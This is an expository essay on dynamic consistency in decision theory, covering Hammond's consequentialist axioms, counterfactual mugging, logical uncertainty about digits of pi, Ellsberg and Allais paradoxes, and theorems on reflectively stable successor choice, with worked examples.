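# Dynamic consistency of decision rules for agents who learn new logical facts

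## Plans, learning and logical facts

A decision rule is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start is still the plan it ranks best at every later point the plan leads to. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, credits Robert Strotz with the first formal study of dynamic inconsistency, in 1956. Most work since then concerns agents who learn ordinary facts, such as the weather or the result of a coin toss. A smaller and newer literature covers agents who learn facts of logic or mathematics, which were true all along and which enough calculation would have revealed.

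Suppose that Ann and Ben own a boat that they cannot both use this summer. They agree that Ann gets it if a certain distant digit of pi is odd, and Ben gets it if the digit is even. Neither knows the digit or can work it out, so each thinks odd and even are equally likely, and they sign the agreement. The next morning a computer prints the digit, which is 7. If they had tossed a coin instead, Ben would have to admit that he had a chance and lost. But here he can point out that Ann's win followed from the definition of pi long before they signed, so no possible course of events would have given him the boat. Should they still follow an agreement that seemed right only because they had not worked out the digit?

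### A small decision tree

The usual apparatus is easiest to see in a case with no mathematics in it. The organiser of a village market must choose on Friday evening between the field and the hall. She will hear a forecast first, either fair or foul. A market in the field is worth 100 to her if Saturday is dry and 0 if it is wet, and the hall is worth 50 in any weather. These numbers are utilities: they measure how much she wants each outcome, whether or not money comes into it. Her beliefs before the forecast, which decision theorists call her prior, are these:

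| | Dry Saturday | Wet Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Fair forecast | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Foul forecast | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A decision tree lays out such a problem in chronological order. In Hammond's version, it has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, chance nodes, where an uncertain event is resolved, and terminal nodes, each with a consequence attached. The organiser's tree starts with a chance node for the forecast. Each branch then leads to a decision node, followed by another chance node for the weather. A subtree consists of a node and everything that can still follow from it. After a foul forecast, the organiser is at the root of a subtree that contains the field, the hall and Saturday's weather, but not the fair forecast.

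A policy is a complete plan, with a choice for every situation the agent might meet. To rate one, the organiser computes its expected utility: she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the formula for an act A as

EU(A) = U(O₁)·P(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·P(Sₙ),

where the S's are the possible states of the world, P gives their probabilities, and the O's are the outcomes of A in those states. She has four policies.

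| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Field whatever the forecast | 0.60 × 100 = 60 |
| Hall whatever the forecast | 50 |
| Field if fair, hall if foul | 0.45 × 100 + 0.50 × 50 = 70 |
| Hall if fair, field if foul | 0.50 × 50 + 0.15 × 100 = 40 |

So she plans to follow the forecast. Suppose the forecast is foul. Under conditioning, the standard rule for learning, she drops the possibilities that the news rules out, here the top row of her prior, and rescales the rest to add up to one. Dry weather now has probability 0.15/0.50 = 0.3, so the field is worth 30 to her, while the hall is still worth 50. She books the hall, as planned. After a fair forecast she would have put dry weather at 0.9 and taken the field, again as planned. Her rule is therefore dynamically consistent on this tree. Her plan's value of 70 is the average of 90 and 50, the best values available in the two subtrees, so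 a plan that did worse in either subtree would do worse overall. She could also have found the policy by backward induction, which starts from the last choices and works back to the first.

Agents do abandon their plans in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of Homer's Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens and then sail home, but who knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. A naive planner sails past unrestrained, wrongly expecting that he will choose to leave. A sophisticated planner predicts that he will choose to stay, so he orders the crew to tie him to the mast. Ulysses would abandon his plan because his wants change. An agent whose wants stay fixed, and who only learns something new, has less excuse for doing so.

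A further premise, which in this setting is called consequentialism, is that a choice depends only on what can still happen, whatever the branches already ruled out had to offer. Suppose the mayor had promised the organiser a prize worth 500 if the forecast was fair. After a foul forecast the prize is gone, and it should make no difference to her choice between field and hall. She should not, for instance, gamble on the field to make up for missing the prize. The psychologists Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000) make the same distinction in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, where dynamic consistency requires a decision maker to follow plans through to the end and consequential consistency requires them to consider only future events and final consequences.

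"Consequentialism" is an unfortunate name for this premise, because in ethics it means the doctrine that the goodness of an act's consequences alone makes it right or wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe used the word for that doctrine in 1958 in order to attack it, as Hammond recounts. The premise about trees leaves open what makes an outcome good. As the encyclopedia entry points out, the description of every outcome of an act can include the fact that the act involves lying, so a person who thinks lying is wrong whatever its results can still ignore dead branches. Hammond, however, calls a rule consequentialist if it depends only on the set of consequences the agent can reach, whatever the shape of the tree that leads to them. His nearest equivalent to ignoring dead branches is "consistency in continuation subtrees", which requires a rule to prescribe the same choice at a node whether one treats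 that node as part of the whole tree or as the start of its own tree. Hammond and others derived most of expected utility theory from premises of this kind.

### Counterfactual mugging

At the market, choosing a whole policy in advance and choosing step by step lead to the same choices. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case where they do not. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people will do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that it landed tails, then asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails.

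Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. Omega will never come back, so paying earns you no reputation. You heard of the game only after the toss, so you could not have committed yourself to paying, say by a contract that costs you $1,000 if you refuse. You also cannot appeal to a parallel world where the coin fell the other way and another version of you collects. If money stands in for utility, the two policies compare as follows.

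| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0. After tails, an agent that conditions on the result no longer counts the heads payoff, so paying is a loss of 100. If it refuses, it departs from the plan it would have rated best before the toss, which is a failure of dynamic consistency. If it pays, it does so for the sake of an outcome it knows did not happen, and gives up consequentialism.

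In the market example, nothing the organiser does after a foul forecast affects her takings after a fair one. In Nesov's game, Omega's prediction ties the payoff on heads to the choice on tails, so the value of a policy does not split into parts that the agent can maximise one at a time. Each path in Hammond's trees has its own fixed consequence, but the heads path in Nesov's game has none until we specify what the agent would do on tails. Strictly, then, the game is not a decision tree of Hammond's kind, and anyone who cites a theorem about such trees against the payer or the refuser needs to explain why it applies.

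Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One defender of paying asked the others to imagine that the coin had come up heads and Omega apologised, saying it would have given you $10,000 but its simulation of you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, the defender argued, you should want to be that kind of person, which means paying when the coin comes up tails. An objector replied that the two results are no longer equally likely because the coin has landed, and that with no second round, you gain nothing by paying the $100.

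Another reader proposed an everyday version. While you are away, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on one of the last two tickets in a draw for $10,000. He picks the losing one and asks you to pay him back. Two people said they would. A further reply noted that Bob, unlike Omega, is a friend who may do you other favours. Willingness to pay Bob is therefore weak evidence about the original case.

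Both sides calculate correctly but disagree about whether the choice should follow the beliefs the agent held before the news or the ones it holds now. A follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), traces the two 0.5s in the payers' calculation to the time before Omega reported the result. The payer therefore acts on odds it no longer believes. Writers on the problem call such an agent updateless because it follows the policy that is best according to its starting beliefs, whatever it has learned since.

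A great deal therefore depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Another of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting this second predictor instead of Omega. A payer expects (1 − p) × $4,950 and a refuser expects p × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent that meets Omega and pays is relying on its old estimate of p as well as its old beliefs about the coin.

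### Facts that were true all along

A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but a logical fact, such as the parity of a distant digit of pi, follows from definitions and axioms and could not have been otherwise. People can still be unsure of such facts. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi and expects the reader to give each possible digit a probability of about one tenth.

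People on a mailing list were already disputing in 1999 whether this is a respectable use of probability. Wei Dai, who later worked on updateless decision theory, observed that the digit he was discussing has a definite value and is not random, and asked what could justify spreading belief evenly over the possibilities. A reply in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations* argued that a coin that has landed on the floor unseen is in the same position. You can look at the coin with a little effort, and a computation is just a more laborious way of looking.

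It is an attractive reply, but the standard theory of belief has no room for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* sets out the usual model, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds, namely those where it is true. The organiser learns that the forecast is foul by discarding the worlds in which it is fair. A theorem, however, is true in every world. It corresponds to the whole set W, which has probability 1 from the outset, and for any proposition A

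P(A given W) = P(A and W) / P(W) = P(A).

Conditioning on a theorem therefore changes no beliefs. The theorem's negation is true in no world, so it has probability 0. If the worlds are the ones that arithmetic allows, Ann and Ben's digit is odd in all of them. An ideal Bayesian (an agent whose beliefs obey the probability axioms and change by conditioning) would then have been certain of this before signing, so the computer's printout would not change its beliefs.

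Philosophers call this certainty about every logical truth logical omniscience, and it is an idealisation that nobody meets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term logical uncertainty for being unsure of logical truths, and notes that an agent might know the exact mathematical description of its universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from it. Chess is a smaller example. Its rules determine the best move in every position, but a player who knows them perfectly still learns something from an hour's analysis. Hammond mentions Zermelo's 1913 result that each player has an optimal strategy, and adds that nobody could conceivably find it.

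Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, saw the difficulty in his own work. In a passage that the philosopher Hacking took up in 1967, he remarked that a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox.

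Ben, who is not an ideal Bayesian, can draw a tree with a branch on which the digit is even. He can then condition on the printout in the ordinary way and cross that branch off. But he cannot describe a possible world to which the branch belonged. One may therefore doubt that he should still act for the sake of that branch, as someone who pays in Nesov's game does for the heads branch. The same doubt applies to a version of the game that replaces the coin with a digit of pi.

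For a single agent, the question is whether a policy it fixed early, on its best beliefs at the time, is still the best one after it has learned something, and whether the answer is different for a digit than for a coin. For several parties, the question is about their bargained weights. Parties with different goals can act together by agreeing on a weight for each one's utility and choosing whatever makes the weighted sum largest. Ann and Ben might have settled on equal weights because neither knew which of them the digit would benefit. If the digit then turns out to give Ann everything she wants without Ben's help, she has a motive to reopen the bargain, but she may or may not have a good reason to.

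## Theorems since 1988: from consistent choice to expected utility

An agent who accepts both dynamic consistency and consequentialism must also accept the sure-thing principle, even though each premise looks modest on its own. Under this principle, a preference between two acts does not depend on the cases in which they have the same result. Savage made the principle an axiom of his theory in 1954. Its proof from the two premises takes three steps, and the longer theorems build on it.

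### The short proof

Four bets on the colour of a ball from an urn are enough for the argument. Hill (2020) sets them out in a version of an example by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, with payoffs in millions of dollars.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| g₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| f₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the ball is blue, f₁ and g₁ both pay 10, while f₂ and g₂ both pay nothing. If it is red or green, f₁ pays the same as f₂, and g₁ the same as g₂. Let A be the event that the ball is not blue. Suppose an agent prefers f₁ to g₁, and someone then looks at the ball and tells her only that A is true.

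1. By dynamic consistency she still prefers f₁ to g₁.
2. By consequentialism the payoffs on blue no longer matter to her. Without them f₁ is the same bet as f₂ and g₁ is the same bet as g₂, so she now prefers f₂ to g₂.
3. By dynamic consistency again, she must have preferred f₂ to g₂ before she heard anything.

So if both bets pay the same on blue, her early preference between them cannot depend on that amount. The argument works for any payoffs and any event she might learn.

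The first and third steps both use a form of dynamic consistency that Wang (2003) states as an axiom in *Conditional preferences and updating*. If an agent would like one plan at least as much as another whatever the news, and strictly more after some news she thinks possible, she prefers that plan before the news arrives. If she had switched to g₁ in the first step, g₁ would have been better after "not blue" and equal after "blue", so she should have preferred g₁ from the start.

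In Ellsberg's urn, a third of the balls are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer f₂ to g₂ but g₁ to f₁. They therefore have to give up one of the premises, and writers since 1989 have disagreed about which.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser has to condition

The market organiser in the earlier example gave probability 0.15 to a foul forecast followed by a dry Saturday and 0.35 to a foul forecast followed by a wet one. The field is worth 100 to her if it is dry and 0 if it is wet. Suppose the hall is worth h instead of 50, and two plans differ only in what she does after a foul forecast. Taking the field in that case adds 0.15 × 100 = 15 to a plan's expected utility, and taking the hall adds 0.50 × h. She therefore plans to take the field if h is below 30.

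Let q be the probability she gives to dry weather after hearing a foul forecast. She will then take the field if 100q is greater than h. Her plan and her later choice agree for every possible h only if q = 0.3, the value that conditioning gives. Suppose she shifted only to 0.4 and the hall were worth 35. On Friday morning she would plan to book the hall, but after the forecast she would value the field at 40 and book that instead. By her starting beliefs, the switch lowers her expected value by 17.5 − 15 = 2.5.

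The general calculation is just as short. If f and g agree outside A, the terms outside A cancel, and

EU(f) − EU(g) = the sum, over the states s in A, of P(s) × [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))].

Dividing by P(A) turns each P(s) into the conditional probability of s given A and does not change the sign, so an agent who conditions ranks f and g the same way before and after learning A. She also satisfies consequentialism, since conditioning gives no weight to states outside A. Siniscalchi (2011) adds that conditioning ensures dynamic consistency provided that the agent's attitude to risk does not change.

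In Nesov's game with Omega the terms outside A do not cancel, because policies that differ on tails also pay differently on heads.

### Hammond's theorem

The calculation above assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. In his 1988 theorem, Hammond instead starts with a rule that picks out acceptable moves in decision trees and derives the agent's preferences from it. His trees have decision, chance and terminal nodes, like the organiser's tree, and also event nodes, where the agent learns something about the state of the world but no odds are stated. Economists use the term "roulette lotteries" for uncertainty with stated odds and "horse lotteries" for uncertainty without them.

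Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, restates the three axioms for trees without event nodes:

- The rule covers almost every finite decision tree that one can build from the consequences under discussion.
- It recommends the same moves at a decision node whether that node is part of a larger tree or the start of its own.
- Its results depend only on which random consequences the tree makes possible.

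In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen, a critic of the theorem, quotes the third axiom: a decision tree's structure "must be irrelevant to the consequences" of acceptable behaviour. So an agent must get the same outcome whether she chooses a complete plan at the start or one move at a time.

From these axioms Hammond derives a preference ordering that is complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive. To see why preferences cannot run in a circle, suppose the organiser prefers the field to the hall, the hall to a barn, and the barn to the field. Offered all three, she has to accept something; say she accepts the field. Now suppose she chooses in two steps, first deciding whether to book the hall or keep looking, and then, if she keeps looking, choosing between the field and the barn. In the second step she takes the barn, as she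 would if those were the only two venues, so she never ends up in the field. But the two-step tree offers the same three results as the plain menu, and the third axiom requires the field to be an acceptable result in both. The same argument works if she accepts the hall or the barn from the menu.

A similar tree gives the independence axiom, which the economist Paul Samuelson formulated in 1952: an agent who prefers lottery L to lottery M also prefers a chance p of L to a chance p of M when the alternative in both cases is the same lottery N. The tree starts with a chance node that leads to a choice between L and M with probability p, and to N otherwise. By the second axiom the agent picks L at the decision node, so the tree gives her L with probability p and N otherwise. If she chooses directly between the two mixtures instead, the possible results are the same, so by the third axiom she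 takes the mixture containing L. Replacing the chance node with an event node gives a sure-thing principle for acts whose outcomes have no stated probabilities.

*Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty* (Hammond and Zank, 2013) follows an earlier analysis by Robin Cubitt in dividing the package of assumptions into dynamic consistency, separability and reduction of sequential choice. Separability concerns how the agent treats dead branches, and reduction concerns the equivalence of choosing a plan all at once and choosing it in steps. Someone who dislikes the conclusion therefore has more than two premises to consider rejecting.

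### What continuity adds

An ordering that satisfies independence need not be an expected-utility ordering. For example, a safety officer might always pick the option with the lowest chance of a death and consider cost only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and mixing two options with a third never reverses her preference between them. But no amount of money makes up for the smallest extra chance of a death, so no single utility scale can represent both her concerns.

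Hammond rules out priority rules like the safety officer's with a continuity condition, under which small changes in probability cannot make an acceptable choice abruptly unacceptable. With this condition added, the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function. Continuity has nothing to do with planning or learning, so an agent can violate it without ever abandoning a plan.

The breadth of the first axiom also matters. A cautious agent facing Ellsberg's urn might consider every possible proportion of green to blue balls and rate each bet by its lowest expected payoff across those proportions. If the only news she can receive is whether the ball is red, she can satisfy both premises. Her rating of a bet is one third of its payoff on red plus two thirds of the lower of its payoffs on green and blue, and working backwards from the news gives the same rating. If she may instead learn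 whether the ball is blue, her plans become inconsistent. Before the news she prefers g₁, which pays with a known probability of two thirds. If she then learns that the ball is not blue, she switches to f₁ because there may be no green balls.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found the general condition under which an agent of this kind stays consistent when she knows the schedule of news in advance. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2023), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found a similar condition for another model of caution, but that condition holds in fewer situations. Hammond's theorem excludes all such agents because it covers every tree, so the agent might learn any event.

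### Branches with probability zero

The first axiom covers "almost" every tree because Hammond excludes chance branches with probability zero. Suppose he allowed them, and one such branch led to a choice between a holiday and a broken leg. The tree would have the same probability distribution over consequences whichever the agent picked, so a rule that judges choices by their consequences would have to accept both. By the second axiom, it would have to accept both wherever that choice came up. The same argument applies to any other pair of consequences, so the agent would be indifferent among all of them.

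Hammond argues that the exclusion is a minor restriction for a single person, because she has no good reason to keep impossible branches in her decision tree. Game theorists do need these branches, because they check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium by asking how the players would respond to a move that nobody will make if the equilibrium holds.

He fixes this by giving such branches an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. He works with ratios of polynomials in ε, which can be added, multiplied, divided and ordered like ordinary numbers. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise chooses between 5 and 3. Choosing 5 gives the whole policy an expected utility of 10 − 5ε, and choosing 3 gives 10 − 7ε, so the first policy is better by the infinitesimal amount 2ε. His axioms then carry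 over almost unchanged. He adds two conditions, one relating choices under infinitesimal probabilities to choices under ordinary ones and the other requiring continuity for ordinary probabilities. Together, the axioms and conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility in this larger number system. She compares the ordinary parts first and uses the ε terms to break ties.

### Theorems without stated odds

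Hammond's chance nodes have given probabilities, whereas Savage's theory derives the agent's probabilities from the bets she is willing to make. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, brought dynamic consistency into Savage's setting. As Wang states their result, an agent who satisfies dynamic consistency and all of Savage's axioms except the sure-thing principle must update by Bayes' rule. Wang does not list consequentialism among the assumptions. Adding it would imply the sure-thing principle, by the short proof, and so restore the full set of Savage's axioms and expected utility.

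Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, does assume consequentialism, a premise about branches that can no longer occur, and derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together. He gives the agent a preference for each event she might learn, and presents his result as the first explicit proof of how dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating are related when no probabilities are given. Epstein and Le Breton use the rest of Savage's axioms to reach a conclusion about updating, whereas Ghirardato adds consequentialism and reaches a conclusion about preferences as well.

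### Avoiding predictable regret

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates his theorem in terms of mistakes that the agent could have foreseen. He takes an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio, for $2,228.41 in total, because the difference seems trifling next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. He can therefore see before he signs that ordering the radio would be a mistake. By contrast, if the organiser books the field after a fair forecast and it rains, she has had bad luck and has nothing to regret in this sense.

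Hammond now starts from a family of "base relations", one for each event. For any two consequences available if that event holds, the relation records which of the two is regrettable, if either is. He calls the family prerational if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite tree, can be explained as avoiding regrettable consequences. His main result is that a family is prerational exactly when each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family as a whole satisfies a strict sure-thing principle. To get subjective probabilities, he adds continuity, some technical assumptions, and the condition that the agent's taste for a prize does not depend on the state in which she receives it. The resulting probabilities are all greater than zero.

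The restatement makes the premises more appealing, but it gets completeness from a definition. Hammond defines an agent as indifferent between two consequences if neither is regrettable. Suppose someone cannot compare a career in law with one in music, and would regret neither. She would still regret neither if the law firm offered £1,000 more. By Hammond's definition she is indifferent between music and law at either salary, yet she prefers the higher salary to the lower, so her preference relation is not transitive and she is irrational according to the theorem. People who believe some options are incomparable will want an argument for this definition. A reader of *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post summarising the 1988 paper of that name, made a similar objection. The reader argued that even if behaviour can be represented by complete preferences, it remains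 open whether we should have complete preferences when we compare our options.

The two premises still constrain an agent's preferences when completeness is dropped. In one standard model, an agent has a set of priors and prefers one act to another only when every prior in the set favours it. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci imposed both premises on this kind of preference in 2008, in a result that *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) discusses. Under both premises, the agent updates by conditioning each prior separately, so she still has a rule for learning even though she no longer has a single probability for each event.

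### What counts as a consequence

All of these results depend on what the description of a consequence includes. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, imagines an argument with a friend, Barbara. You have decided to leave the room, and you will slam the door if you think she would have started shouting had you stayed. Because your choice depends on what Barbara would have done had you stayed, you are a consequentialist only if the consequence includes that as well as what actually happens.

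Someone who pays Omega could likewise describe the loss as "losing $100 under a policy that would have won $10,000 on heads". Paying would then be consistent with consequentialism. But Hammond's theorem applies only if any consequence can appear at the end of any branch, including in trees with no coin and no Omega, where that description makes no sense. The more history an agent includes in her consequences, the fewer such trees she can make sense of, and the less the theorem applies to her.

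Perea's own results concern two ways of making consequentialism precise for games. In the weaker version, a player's ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of the consequences she expects from them. In the stronger version, her rankings come from utilities attached to those consequences. The stronger version implies the weaker, but Perea constructs a three-player game, with imperfectly observed past moves, in which a player satisfies only the weaker. That player's strength of preference is not additive, meaning that the strength of her preference for x over z is not the sum of the strengths of her preferences for x over y and for y over z.

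He also finds three cases where the versions coincide: the player has only two strategies, everyone sees all past moves, or there are two players who never forget what they did or knew. In each case, the player's preferences must have an expected-utility form and none of her strategies can be weakly dominated (never better than another, and sometimes worse). Writing utilities at the ends of a tree, as almost everyone does, is therefore a harmless way to express consequentialism in many games, though not all.

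### Leaders who choose their successors

A more recent theorem, in the forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (online by June 2026), is about an agent's successor rather than its later self. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build its successor, it will only build one that thinks the same way in that respect. An agent that accepts any plan with good enough expected utility is not reflectively stable in how it chooses plans. It would approve of a successor like itself, but it might also approve of one that maximises expected utility, since a maximiser's results would also be good enough.

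In the forum theorem, an agent faces a scenario, which is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each available action. The agent is consequentialist if the list alone determines its action, or the probability of each action. This condition is very weak; even an agent that always takes the first action satisfies it. A retiring leader picks a successor based only on the list of overall lotteries that the candidates offer. Chance then picks a scenario, and the successor acts. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would get the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice gives the same overall lottery as picking that candidate.

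The proof centers on two situations that such a leader cannot tell apart. An example is a canteen manager who always orders the first drink on the supplier's list. In each situation below, the two lists are equally likely to arrive.

| Possible lists | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| "tea, coffee" or "coffee, tea" | Orders the first drink listed: half tea, half coffee | Always orders tea: tea for sure |
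| "tea, coffee" or "tea, tea" | Orders coffee if it is listed: half tea, half coffee | Orders the first drink listed: tea for sure |

To appoint someone who orders as he does, the manager must pick the first candidate in the top row and the second in the bottom row. But in both rows, the first candidate gives an even chance of tea or coffee, and the second gives tea for sure. If he decides by results alone, he must make the same choice in both rows, so he fails in one of them. This problem arises because he chose tea over coffee in one scenario and coffee over tea in another. The post constructs the same pair of situations for any leader who declines a shift in probabilities in one scenario and the opposite shift in another.

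The rest of the argument is geometric. A lottery over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and a shift from one lottery to another is an arrow. Consider the set of all shifts that a stable leader could have made in some scenario but declined. As the manager's case illustrates, this set never contains both an arrow and its opposite. A second construction with successors shows that the set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its arrows. The set and its mirror image, which consists of the opposite arrows, are therefore convex and share no arrows, so by a standard theorem they can be separated by a flat surface called a hyperplane.

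Now take the arrow u that stands at right angles to this surface and points away from the declined shifts. It has one component for each outcome. No declined shift moves the leader forward along u, so the leader always picks a lottery with the largest possible value of

u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ,

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes. This is the formula for expected utility, with the components of u as the utilities.

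Some declined shifts may lie in the surface itself, where the first set of utilities leaves a tie. The proof then repeats the argument inside the surface to find a second set of utilities that breaks the tie, and so on until no ties remain. An "expected utility maximiser" in this theorem is therefore an agent with a sequence of utility functions, each breaking the ties left by the one before. The safety officer would qualify if she had a rule for every remaining tie. Because the theorem does not assume continuity, its conclusion is weaker than Hammond's expected-utility result.

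The converse is easier to prove. A maximiser's double does as well as possible in each scenario, and averaging over the scenarios preserves this, so no other candidate can offer a better overall lottery.

The manager's failure is less damning than it may look, because he could appoint the right person every time if he asked how the candidates order drinks instead of looking only at what they end up serving. The proof rules this out by applying consequentialism to the choice of a successor as strictly as to the choice of a drink. A defender of some other decision rule can reply that a leader who wants a like-minded successor has every reason to consider the candidates themselves.

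The post's author hopes that something similar holds for thinking, since choosing a thought is a little like choosing which agent to be a moment later. But the post also gives reasons for doubt: thinking is computation and improves the agent's predictions, while the proof assumes that the odds of the scenarios are the same whichever successor is chosen.

### What the proofs take as given about the tree

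The theorems use different axioms but model the agent's decision problem in the same way, and that model does not easily fit an agent who is unsure of a digit of pi. The theorems all rely on the following assumptions.

1. The agent has the whole tree, or the full list of states and acts, before her first choice. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes this as a complete and correctly specified model, and studies trees that grow in ways the agent cannot model in full.
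2. Every branch that matters to a choice can really happen. Hammond gives each one a positive or an infinitesimal probability, and Wang's axiom makes an exception for events that the agent considers to have no chance of happening.
3. The consequence at the end of a path does not depend on what the agent would have done on some other path. Omega's game breaks this assumption.
4. The odds of each piece of news may depend on moves the agent has already made, but not on how she is going to respond to the news.
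5. News only removes branches. What remains is a part of the original tree, with the same consequences at its ends, and the agent learns nothing that she had not already listed as a possibility.
6. The agent can see, at no cost, what every policy leads to. She also notices when two trees of different shapes offer the same results.
7. A consequence is worth as much to her after the news as before it.
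8. She could have faced any other problem built from the same consequences, however odd the combination, and her rule has an answer for it.

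## Replies since 1989: which premise to give up

Many people prefer 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect, because dividing the odds in the first pair by four gives the odds in the second. It conflicts with expected utility. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires

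u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000), which contradicts the second preference. By Hammond's theorem, people with these preferences must reject one of his premises, and since 1989 defenders of the preferences have argued about which one.

### A raffle in two stages

Suppose a man with these preferences holds a raffle ticket. There is a 75% chance that it wins nothing. Otherwise he goes to a desk and chooses between 3,000 in cash and a spin of a wheel that pays 4,000 with probability 80%. Before the draw, planning to spin gives him a 20% chance of 4,000, and planning to take the cash gives him a 25% chance of 3,000, so he plans to spin. But if he reaches the desk, he is choosing between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and he prefers the cash. He has learned only that he is still in the raffle, which he had already allowed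 for in his plan.

Now suppose that before the draw he can swap his ticket for one with a 20% chance of 3,900. He likes this less than a 20% chance of 4,000 but more than a 25% chance of 3,000. What he does depends on how he treats his own plans.

| Chooser | What he does | What he gets, seen from before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps the ticket, expecting to spin, but takes the cash at the desk | 25% chance of 3,000 |
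| Sophisticated | Foresees that he would take the cash, so he swaps | 20% chance of 3,900 |
| Resolute | Keeps the ticket, resolves to spin, and spins although he would now rather have the cash | 20% chance of 4,000 |

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the naive and sophisticated choosers to Strotz's 1956 work on changing tastes, and the resolute chooser to McClennen's 1990 book. In her analysis, the naive chooser gives up dynamic consistency. The resolute chooser gives up consequentialism, since he would have taken the cash if he had faced the same choice on its own.

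Less obviously, the sophisticated man violates reduction, the assumption that choosing a plan all at once is equivalent to choosing it in steps. He never adopts a plan that he will later abandon, and at the desk he would ignore the dead branch. But he would choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over the swap if both came as simple tickets, and he passes up the same chance when getting it takes two steps.

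### Risks already borne

Howard Raiffa had argued against such preferences in 1968, using another pair of choices, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In Raiffa's version, as Lotito presents it, you draw a ball from an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If it is orange, you get a prize Q. If it is white, you choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Raiffa asks whether your choice after a white ball would depend on what Q was. He also asks whether, if you had to announce your choice at 8:55, before the 9:00 draw, it would differ from the choice you would make at 9:05.

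If you answer no to both questions, the choice you announce at 8:55 cannot depend on Q, but for most people it does. If Q is $1 million, they announce the sure million, because they then get a million whatever they draw. If Q is nothing, they announce the gamble, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers yes to Raiffa's first question. In his view, a person who has come through a risk has borne it, so the risk is gone in the sense of consumed, "rather than gone in the sense of irrelevant". The man at the raffle desk should therefore keep evaluating the whole prospect, including the 75% chance of nothing that he has survived. He still compares a 20% chance of 4,000 with a 25% chance of 3,000, as he did before the draw, so he spins the wheel.

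But suppose the raffle paid 3,000 on the other branch instead of nothing. Planning to take the cash would then guarantee him 3,000, while planning to spin would leave a 5% chance of nothing. If he values certainty enough to have the usual preferences, he may well plan to take the cash. On Machina's account he then takes it at the desk too, although he would spin in the original raffle, and the cash and the wheel are the same in both. Someone who thinks the market organiser should ignore the mayor's lost prize will think this man should ignore the lost branch. Machina's defender can reply that running a risk of going home with nothing is something that happened to the man, and that he may reasonably care about it. But then the risk seems to belong in the description of the consequence, and a consequentialist can care about it too.

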